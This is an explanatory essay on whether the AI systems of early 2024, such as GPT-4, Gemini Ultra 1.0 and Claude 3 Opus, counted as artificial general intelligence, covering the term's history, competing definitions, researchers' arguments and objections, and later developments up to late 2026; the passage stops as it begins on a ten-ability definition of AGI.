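# Did AI reach general intelligence by early 2024, and who can use it?

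## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and which systems existed in early 2024?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, roughly as a person can, rather than a fixed set of them. Researchers agree on little beyond that description, so they disagree about whether AGI exists yet. The candidates are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University wrote that the language models of the time were already AGI. Several generations of much stronger models have not settled the question. In September 2026, OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or be about to arrive, with its new model Astra, as Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularize the term, had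 been using Astra and thought it still lacked a creative spark.

### Where the term came from

The founders of AI research in the 1950s wanted to build general machine intelligence. This proved very hard. During the 1970s and 1980s, most of the field turned to programs specialized for single domains (Wang 2007, *Artificial General Intelligence*).

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud about military technologies. He meant systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, quote this definition and note that it concerns how the machine works as well as what it can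 do.

Gubrud's phrase did not catch on, and another group arrived at it independently a few years later. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the provisional title "Real AI". He told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that the title was a problem because specialised AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, but he received no better suggestion. He heard about Gubrud's article only some years later.

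The futurist Ray Kurzweil used an existing term, "strong AI", for much the same idea. Goertzel and Pennachin rejected that term partly because its opposite is "weak AI", an odd name for a program that plays chess as well as IBM's Deep Blue. The phrase also already had a meaning in philosophy. John Searle used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, which is a different question from how many tasks the computer can do.

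The term that stuck for the opposite of AGI was "narrow AI", which Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked up from Kurzweil. *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the book's opening chapter by Pennachin and Goertzel, applies it to programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or proving theorems. The chapter's definition of AGI is much more demanding than what most people mean by the term today. An AGI would solve complex problems in many domains and would control itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions".

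The book came out in 2006. About 40 researchers attended a workshop the same year, and an annual conference began in 2008. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the workshop showed him how many AI researchers had AGI ambitions and kept quiet about them for fear of damaging their reputations. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, regards the AGI label as "a pejorative". In her view, it split the profession into people pursuing the real goal and people supposedly wasting their time on games, although work on games later helped the whole field.

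The meaning of AGI also narrowed. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots continued to struggle with physical objects, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI then dropped the physical world. They came to cover what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. A language model that only reads and writes could not have been a candidate for AGI if the definition still required greasing a car.

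### Generality and performance level

People use the term AGI to claim two different things about a system. One is generality, the range of tasks the system can attempt with some competence, including tasks it wasn't trained to do. The other is performance, how well it does those tasks compared with people, from unskilled adults to the best experts.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify AI systems by generality and performance. They class Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as a narrow system that performs at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults. They class Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, as a general system at the lowest level that counts as AI, meaning it performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Llama 2 could respond to requests for a poem, a summary of a contract or the solution to an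 algebra problem, but it did many such tasks badly.

Gubrud's 1997 definition required both generality and some level of skill. The researchers who revived the term cared mostly about generality. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a later book on the foundations of the field, describe intelligence as a general-purpose capability that extends to fundamentally new areas, and they name no level of skill that a system has to reach. In an earlier text, which Wang quotes, they said that an AGI needs the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience", rather than the ability to solve every kind of problem. On this view, a system with little skill can qualify if it can learn. Goertzel also concedes that no real intelligence is totally general, so generality is a matter of degree.

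Agüera y Arcas holds to something like the older usage. He complained to Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence, or even consciousness. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, think that a model that can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct is not yet good enough for its generality to count as AGI in the full sense.

The two dimensions are also harder to separate than the chess example suggests, because Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches some chosen threshold of performance. In September 2023, they judged that the leading language models matched a typical skilled adult at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple programming, and were nearer to an unskilled person at most others. They therefore placed language models in their grid twice, as general systems at the lowest level and as narrow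 systems at the next level up. Much of the argument over whether these models were AGI comes from people looking at different cells of that grid, and formal definitions of AGI differ largely in which cell they require.

### How a large language model works

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, usually billions of them, called parameters or weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers. The program processes text as tokens, which are short common words or fragments of longer ones, with about four tokens to every three English words. During training, it predicts the next token of a text, and the procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Repeating this over a large part of the public internet produces a model that can continue almost any text plausibly. To answer a question, the model computes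 a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one, and the model runs again on the longer text until the answer is complete.

A model trained only to continue text is awkward to use, because it may follow a question with another question. Developers therefore add a second stage of training, in which people judge sample answers and the developers adjust the model to give the kind people prefer. *GPT-4*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports that this second stage made the model easier to steer but did not improve its exam results, and made them worse unless OpenAI actively worked to prevent it. The model's abilities seemed to come mainly from predicting text. The case for generality starts with text prediction because the model could take the exams even though OpenAI had not trained it specifically for them.

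The text that a user gives a model is called the prompt, and a model can pick up a new task from the prompt alone. Suppose a parcel company pastes in four customer complaints, each followed by the name of the department that should handle it, and then a fifth complaint with no department. The model will usually name a sensible department, even though nobody trained it to sort this company's mail. Researchers call this few-shot learning, or zero-shot learning when the prompt contains an instruction but no examples. Despite the name, the model's weights do not change, and a new conversation starts with no trace of the four examples. The prompt has a maximum size, called the context length, which developers state in tokens.

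A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models can take the same test. Developers in this period often cited MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice problems in 57 subjects from mathematics to law. In a statement that Fierce Network carried as *Google CEO announces the next chapter of the Gemini era*, Google's chief executive claimed that Gemini Ultra 1.0, his company's own model, was the first to outperform human experts on MMLU. Even if that is true, a machine with a good exam score cannot necessarily do what a person with that score can do, as Mitchell told Scientific American.

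Most people use AI models through a chat website or app. Software developers can also use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send text to a model on the company's servers and receive the reply. Some models have "open weights", meaning that the model's developer publishes the weights and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's weights and, according to *Everything you need to know about GPT-4*, withheld even the model's size.

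### The systems of early 2024

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. At the end of March 2024, the main frontier models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra 1.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The table also includes closely related models and the two best-known open models of the time.

| System | Developer | Release | Input | Context length (tokens) | Open weights |
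|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | text; images later | 8,192 (32,768 for some users) | no |
| Llama 2 | Meta | 18 July 2023 | text | 4,096 | yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 6 November 2023 (preview) | text, images | 128,000 | no |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral AI | December 2023 | text | about 32,000 | yes |
| Gemini Ultra 1.0 | Google | 8 February 2024 | text, images | about 32,000 | no |
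| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 15 February 2024 (limited preview) | text, images, audio, video | 128,000 (1 million for some users) | no |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 4 March 2024 | text, images | 200,000 | no |

Some of these systems reached users in stages. *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) reported GPT-4's release the day it happened, but only paying ChatGPT subscribers could use it immediately. Developers had to join a waiting list for the API, and image input was not yet public. Google had shown Gemini Ultra 1.0 in December 2023, two months before *Google renames Bard to Gemini, launches paid 'Gemini Advanced' with Ultra 1.0* (9to5Google, 2024) reported its release in a paid product.

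All these models produced text, including essays, translations, computer code, tables, and answers to questions about a photograph. The most visible change within the year was in how much input they could accept. Crouse (2023), in *OpenAI DevDay*, gives the context length of GPT-4 Turbo as the equivalent of 300 pages of a standard book, sixteen times what the basic version of GPT-4 had accepted eight months earlier. GPT-4 Turbo could also call several functions at once. In a function call, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as for a weather report or a database search, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt.

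Nobody had yet trained these frontier models specifically to work at a problem for thousands of tokens, notice a mistake and go back. Users had found that GPT-4 did better on hard problems if they told it to write out its steps first, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. But OpenAI admitted that GPT-4 could be confidently wrong and that it did not take care to double-check its work. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available model trained for long reasoning, in September 2024.

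They could not reliably operate a computer either. A model could write a program or explain which menu to open, but it could not reliably look at a screen, click, type and recover when something unexpected appeared. Anthropic released a first, error-prone version of this ability in October 2024. Progress since then has come partly from better models and partly from better harnesses, the software that gives a model its task, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

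They also had no lasting memory. OpenAI began testing a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024, but it saved short notes about a user and added them to later prompts, without changing the model itself. GPT-4 knew little about events after September 2021, when most of its training data ended, and OpenAI wrote that it "does not learn from its experience". Pennachin and Goertzel listed getting better at new types of problem with experience among the abilities an AGI should have, but GPT-4 could do this only until its prompt was full.

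## Why do some researchers say that AGI had already arrived?

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in the magazine Noema in October 2023, makes the claim most directly. In it, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that models such as ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They knew that these models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but thought that being general was enough to count as AGI. In their view, a system free of every such flaw would be a superintelligence, and building one is a separate project.

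### The argument from generality

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig start from narrow AI, such as MYCIN, a program of the 1970s that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments. They also count a system as narrow if engineers train it on many jobs at once, because it still does only the jobs that the engineers had in mind when they collected the data. They name five ways in which the new models were general:

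- Topics: the models learn from text about anything that people have discussed online.
- Tasks: one model can answer questions, summarise, translate, write stories, handle customer support and call on other software.
- Modalities: the most popular models handled text and images, some handled audio and video too, and a few worked with robots' sensors and motors.
- Languages: the models converse in dozens of languages and can translate even between pairs for which the training data contain no example translations.
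- Instructability: the models can pick up a new task from the prompt.

The argument depends mostly on instructability, the model's ability to learn a task from the prompt. Because a user can describe a task that nobody has ever set before, this ability is harder to explain if the model is just a very large bundle of narrow skills. A sceptic could more easily explain the model's range of topics, tasks, media and languages that way, by attributing it to the range of the training data. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give the example of "equiantonyms", a made-up word for pairs of opposites that have the same number of letters. No engineer ever collected training data on equiantonyms, so they define the word in a prompt and ask for examples.

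They do not report how well any model did. Counting letters was awkward for models of that time because they received words as tokens rather than letters. A model that responds sensibly to a strange request has shown some generality, but it may still get the answer wrong.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also wrote that the models could perform competently at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, if someone can pose and answer it in natural language and measure the result. About a week later, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, called this obviously false in their reply, *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). Their counterexamples included checking whether a claim is true, cross-examining a hostile witness and understanding a full-length book.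 They added that the models could not reliably count, multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess, although the training text presumably explains how to do all of these.

Marcus and Davis were right on this point. Multiplication is an information task with a clear score, and the Noema essay acknowledges that the models made arithmetic mistakes. But their examples are stronger evidence of poor performance than of a lack of generality. GPT-4 could attempt every task on the list, including the cross-examination, although it did several of them badly.

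Marcus and Davis also attack the argument from generality itself, less successfully. They argue that a mechanism can turn out to be useful for unexpected purposes without being intelligent. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games and later used them to train neural networks, and physicists built the World Wide Web to share papers before people used it for shopping, yet neither is AGI. This is true, but a graphics chip needs new software for each new task, whereas a user can give a language model a new task in a sentence. Marcus and Davis also point out that engineers in robotics, planning and game playing made little use of language models, and say that everyone would use a real AGI for everything. But general intelligence doesn't remove the need for specialized tools, since firms buy calculators even though their employees have general intelligence.

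### The ENIAC comparison

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect people to look back on the models of 2023 as they now look back on ENIAC, the American computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people consider it the first general-purpose electronic computer because its operators could program it with loops and conditional instructions, which earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer lacked.

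The comparison makes language models seem somewhat more general than anyone has shown them to be. Alan Turing worked out an exact meaning for generality in computers in the 1930s. A universal machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. With enough of both, a machine like ENIAC could run the programs on a modern laptop. Nobody has shown anything similar for language models, and there is no reason to think that GPT-4 could do whatever a 2026 model can, even if it ran for a year. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran made a related point in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He said that Turing had a clear idea of universality in computation, but he doubts that Turing would have applied it to intelligence.

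In their Noema essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that AGI has already arrived, which is in tension with their view that general intelligence is continuous and needs a scorecard with many dimensions rather than a yes or a no. Part of their evidence for that view comes from Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, who examined abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. If a test contains only sums with five-digit numbers and gives no credit for partly correct answers, small models score zero, and the score rises sharply once models reach a certain size. If the test also includes shorter sums and gives credit for each correct digit, the improvement is gradual.

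If ability grows gradually, the point at which it becomes AGI is a matter of choice. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answer that systems that attempt whatever task a user describes still differ in kind from systems that do a fixed set of tasks. GPT-4 was clearly in the first group. But so was GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020. It could also learn tasks from its prompt, yet very few people called it an AGI. Counting GPT-4 as AGI but not GPT-3 therefore requires a threshold of performance as well as generality.

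### Four explanations of the resistance

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggest that one reason most commentators did not agree with them is a healthy distrust of tests, which they share. Like Mitchell, they think an exam score means less for a machine than for a person, because a model's training may have closely matched the questions. They accept that the models that passed medical exams were not qualified to be doctors.

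Another explanation is that some critics have a theory of intelligence to defend. Noam Chomsky argued from linguistics that language models have defects that no one can fix, and Marcus thinks that robust AI must manipulate symbols explicitly. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish prescriptive critics, who say that a system has to work in a particular way to count as AGI, from empirical critics, who say that a particular method will not succeed. They reject the prescriptive view because a good test should be enough, and they think that passing such a test refutes the empirical view.

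Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also suspect that people want to keep something special for humans, or for living things. Much of this part of the essay is about consciousness, which they would leave out of the definition of AGI because nobody knows how to measure it, and because discovering that a model was or wasn't conscious would not change how well it did any task. Their remaining explanation is economic. People who fear losing work or status to AI have a reason to deny that it is intelligent. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accuse them of confusing what AGI ought to be with what it is.

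Marcus found all this condescending and reported that Melanie Mitchell did too. It is also a weak argument, because a person can deny that AGI exists out of pride or fear for their salary and still be right. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig mention only briefly that people disagree about where the threshold for AGI lies, although that disagreement alone may explain most of the resistance.

### The weaker claim in "Sparks"

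In March 2023, seven months before the Noema essay, Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, and the team had tested an early version of GPT-4 before its release. Their claim was more cautious than the essay's. They wrote that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early and still incomplete version of an AGI.

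The team did not know what was in GPT-4's training data and assumed that it might include every published benchmark, so they made up their own tasks. They asked for a proof, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. They asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs in three rows of three on the book and resting the laptop on top. They also asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in technical documents. To check that GPT-4 had not memorised the code, they deleted the part that drew the horn and asked the model to put it back, which it did in the right place.

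Experiments like these can show that a model is able to do something, and they make plain memorisation an unlikely explanation, but they cannot show how often the model succeeds. The researchers chose the tasks and judged the answers themselves, usually from a handful of attempts and without a human comparison group. Outsiders could not repeat the work because OpenAI trained the model further before releasing it. Bubeck and his colleagues admitted that their approach was subjective and informal.

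In one small test, the researchers gave GPT-4 a hundred random problems of the form "multiply two one-digit numbers, multiply two others, add the results". It got 58 right. When they told it to write out the steps, it got every problem right, even with numbers up to 40. Someone who tried only one problem could have concluded either that GPT-4 could do this arithmetic or that it couldn't.

Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft took their idea of intelligence from a 1994 statement, signed by 52 psychologists, that listed reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. The Microsoft team doubted GPT-4's ability to plan and thought it arguably couldn't learn from experience, because nothing it did changed its weights. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, considering the same kind of model, made learning from the prompt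 central to their case. The two groups agreed about what happens within a conversation but disagreed about whether it counts as learning if the model doesn't retain it for the next one.

### The argument from the best explanation

The fullest version of the case is an invited comment by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, published in Nature in February 2026. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. According to Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, Chen and colleagues think general intelligence requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within those fields. They don't think it requires perfection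 or mastery of every subject, since no person has either. Nor do they think it requires a humanlike mind or abilities beyond the human range.

The Noema essay is mainly a list of things that models can do. Chen and colleagues add an account of how anyone could tell that something is intelligent. We cannot look inside other people's heads to check that they understand, so we watch what they do, talk to them and see what problems they can solve. No single test decides it, but at some point general intelligence becomes the best explanation of everything we have seen. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, and a doctor uses it to identify the disease that best explains a patient's symptoms. Chen and colleagues argue that we should judge machines the same way, and they conclude that current language models have general intelligence.

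They sort the evidence into three increasingly demanding tiers. The last column of the table shows how the systems of early 2024 compare with each tier.

| Tier | What it asks for | Chen and colleagues on the models of early 2026 | The systems of early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | basic literacy, adequate conversation | met | met |
| Expert level | gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | met | not shown; the main evidence is later |
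| Superhuman level | revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | not claimed, and not needed for general intelligence | no evidence |

Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* reproduces the passage in which Chen and colleagues set out their evidence. They cite a Turing test in March 2025, in which people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, and gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems first reached in July 2025. They also cite theorems that models helped leading mathematicians to prove and hypotheses that later held up in experiments. Almost none of this evidence was available in March 2024. Chen and colleagues were writing about the models of their own time, so their article is not evidence that GPT-4 reached the expert level.

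Someone could still argue from the lowest tier alone that GPT-4 had general intelligence. Daily Nous quotes Chen and colleagues as saying that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than the models provide. We don't require an olympiad medal from a stranger, so by this argument we shouldn't require one from GPT-4. But we know enough about people to be almost certain that a stranger who can hold a conversation can also learn a new job, remember yesterday and find the way home. Nobody could assume that GPT-4 had such abilities because it conversed fluently, and often it lacked them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the same point about exams.

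The inference was also weaker in early 2024 because another explanation still fitted the facts fairly well. The models may have absorbed so much text that they could meet most requests by recombining pieces of it, and would fail where that text didn't help. Critics call such a system a "stochastic parrot", and it would be expected to multiply badly and plan poorly, as the models did. An olympiad gold medal is much harder to explain this way, because the problems are new every year.

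### The objections, and how good the answers are

Chen and colleagues reply to a long list of objections, most in a paragraph or less. Readers of Daily Nous, many of them philosophers, thought several of the replies were too quick.

Critics say that language models have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues answer that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different. By this standard, someone who can say what happens to a glass dropped on tile, and what would happen if it fell on a pillow, has a model of falling glasses. Ali Hasan objected that this conflicts with John Searle's "Chinese room" argument, which Chen and colleagues do not address. Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but gives good written answers in Chinese by following a rulebook. If he is right that nobody in the room understands Chinese, then correct answers,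 including answers about what would have happened, do not guarantee understanding.

Language models sometimes invent facts, known as hallucinations, but these researchers say that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. This comparison leaves out how predictable the errors are. One commenter pointed out that a philosophy professor can usually say which of her answers might be wrong, and that we could check this against her actual errors. The commenter considers a language model's mistakes much less predictable. This objection applies especially to GPT-4, which makes mistakes confidently.

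A language model needs an enormous amount of text to learn a concept that a child learns from a few examples. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. This reply works if intelligence means what a system can do after training. It does not answer the objection under the older definitions of AGI that are based on a system's capacity to learn, because under those definitions slow learning is itself a lack of intelligence.

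Critics also object that the models have no goals of their own. Chen and colleagues agree that the models act only when a user prompts them, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, who would be intelligent even if she spoke only when asked a question. Will Conner, another commenter, thought this did not answer people who believe general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them. He is right that the oracle example assumes what it is meant to prove. But most definitions of AGI do not mention goals, and a firm that wants its accounts done may prefer a system without them.

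Chen and colleagues say that requiring a body for general intelligence is a human-centred bias. They point out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it, and say that we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. Daniel Story replied that their own definition is human-centred, since it requires almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can do, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body. The alien might be intelligent and still fail the definition. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly complains that Chen and colleagues begin with general intelligence and slip into talking about AGI. The difference matters because "general intelligence" is a loose everyday phrase, while many people use "AGI" for a system that could take over most human work. An alien on the radio could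 be highly intelligent but unable to do most of that work.

### Whether behaviour can settle it

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, raised a deeper objection under the same Daily Nous post, arguing that good answers alone do not make a system intelligent. A machine that looked up its replies in an enormous table, with a good reply to every possible conversation, would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent.

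Maudlin thinks we can treat a person and a computer differently without being biased. When we judge that another person is intelligent, we rely on knowing that they have a human brain and are not secretly reading answers off a phone. Similarly, he says, a glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it would not be enough if we heard that a factory was making convincing fakes, even though real apples looked the same as before. Maudlin thinks that because we know how engineers made language models, we cannot infer intelligence from their behaviour.

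Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, has made much the same objection by comparing AI to stage magic. He argues that an imitation of thought does not become thought by becoming more convincing, just as a conjuror's trick does not become real magic when the conjuror gets better at it.

Maudlin's table shows that a system could in principle behave intelligently without being intelligent, but not that language models are such systems. The table would have to be larger than the visible universe, so GPT-4 can't be using one to produce its answers. Maudlin responds that language models prove that an unintelligent system can behave intelligently and be much smaller than that. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question. His argument about background knowledge is better, and it weakens the claim that we should judge machines exactly as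 we judge people.

How much this objection matters depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI must understand, or think somewhat as we do, a list of achievements can never quite settle whether a machine qualifies. The objection doesn't matter if AGI only has to do certain work, since an employer could replace an accountant with Maudlin's table even if the table didn't understand accounting.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

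In February 2026, Chen and colleagues did not claim that any model had reached their superhuman tier. A candidate emerged on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero, and these points govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

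The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the developers of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, checked the proof within a day. Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that he had proved exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, some written by third parties in other programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. This leaves very little doubt that the result is correct.

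The Lean and Mathlib communities vouch for the proof, but their statement does not mention AI. Most of what we know about Claude's part comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his note that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he steered the project towards a promising approach, and an internal version of Claude then made technical advances beyond his own command of the mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided whether to pay. Its president said that the rules dated from before AI.

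As a feat of mathematics, this proof surely belongs in the superhuman tier, since generations of mathematicians had tried and failed to find one. It is less clear whether it was a breakthrough in ideas. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had found many familiar ideas in an earlier AI proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but his first impression, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, was that the new proof used something completely different. Nobody had yet had time to digest its 17 million lines. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, complaining that mathematicians had so far learned "almost nothing mathematically" from it.

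The proof is also a result in only one field, mathematics, where a computer can check whether an attempt has succeeded. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Such uneven performance would be weak evidence of generality. The proof is good evidence against the stronger forms of the parrot objection, at least for the models of late 2026. It has no bearing on whether GPT-4 was an AGI in 2024, because the model that produced it was far more capable than GPT-4 and because Chen and colleagues never required superhuman achievement for general intelligence.

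### Who moved the goalposts?

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard for AGI. Chen and colleagues, in a passage that a reader copied into the online notes *February 4, 2026* (2026), call it dogma when hypotheses "retreat before each new success" and always predict failure just beyond what machines can currently do. Johnson reports a related complaint that the leaders of AI companies ask for perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries because these would be profitable, although we ask none of this of an ordinary person before calling them intelligent. Marcus called the Noema essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting", meaning that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had weakened the standard.

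Earlier definitions give Marcus some support. Gubrud's 1997 definition already required human-level work, and in 2005 Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer, proposed testing machines by whether they could do the jobs that people are paid to do. Sceptics who denied in 2023 that GPT-4 was an AGI because it could not do most people's jobs were using a standard that dates back to at least 1997. Marcus consulted Goertzel and Legg when he wrote his own criteria in 2022, which included human-level reliability. He later asked Legg about the Noema essay, and says that Legg agreed that it had lowered the bar.

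Researchers have always had more than one standard for AGI. Goertzel and Wang cared more about generality than about skill, so Agüera y Arcas and Norvig can claim them as predecessors. Dropping physical work from the definition helped language models more than any other change and made AGI easier to reach, though few people on either side mention it.

The complaint about retreating sceptics is fair if they said that only an intelligent machine could pass a certain test, then lost interest in the test once a machine passed it. Even then, changing the test is sometimes right. If a model passes a bar exam but cannot do a lawyer's work, the exam was a poor measure of what we wanted to know. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves say that people should amend a test that turns out to be insufficient.

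A sceptic can avoid the charge by committing to a standard before machines reach it. Marcus did so in 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2029. His list of tasks included cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, answering questions about a novel reliably, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.

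## Which definitions of AGI did the systems of early 2024 meet?

As Morris and colleagues point out, failing some of the tasks on Marcus's list may show that a system is not an AGI, but it is unclear whether passing all of them would show that it is one. Other researchers have tried to define AGI more completely, by how well a system does a wide range of tasks, whether it has each of the main human mental abilities, whether it could do people's jobs, or how efficiently it learns. GPT-4, Gemini Ultra 1.0 and Claude 3 Opus met the least demanding of these definitions and failed the others, although the published scores make some of those failures look more precise than they are.

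### Levels of AGI

In November 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed a grid with five levels of AI performance. Both narrow and general systems can reach any level.

| Level | Performance compared with people | Examples of narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
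| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; language models writing short essays | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly; the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue; the Go program AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none |

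Under Morris and colleagues' definition, a general system reaches a level of AGI if it performs at that level or better on most cognitive tasks. These include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks. They classed the leading language models of September 2023 as "Emerging AGI" rather than "Competent AGI" because the models fell short of skilled adults at too many tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

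This result depends heavily on the comparison group. From Level 2 upwards, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill. Most adults cannot program at all, so GPT-4 could beat the typical adult with very modest code, but to be Competent it had to match the typical programmer. GPT-4 was far above the average person in law, chemistry, accounting and programming, but it may have been below the average practitioner in most of these fields. People who argue about whether GPT-4 was "better than humans" often don't say which comparison they are making.

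The label "Emerging AGI" also causes some confusion because it contains the word AGI. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at this level, and say that Competent AGI is closest to what many earlier writers meant. On their scheme, the Noema essay was right that language models had become general but applied the name AGI one level too early.

Morris and colleagues reached these verdicts without running a test. They call their placements approximate, propose no benchmark and decline to say what proportion of tasks a system must pass, except that it will probably be very high but less than 100%. These gaps matter less for showing that a system has not reached a level than for showing that it has. Morris and colleagues say that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately is enough to rule out a level. Such tasks are easy to find for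 GPT-4, which could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers or remember a conversation from the previous day.

The same rule makes even the "Emerging" (Level 1) rating a little less secure. An unskilled person can also remember yesterday's conversation, which GPT-4 could not do. GPT-4 qualifies only if we treat such failures as exceptions among the many tasks it could do, which seems reasonable but is a judgement.

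Morris and colleagues did not rate Claude 3 Opus, which came out after they made these judgements, but it was probably at the same level as GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into one index. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.2 on this index and Claude 3 Opus scores 126.5. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scores 161.7.

### Ten mental abilities

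*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure numerically how close a model is to AGI. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

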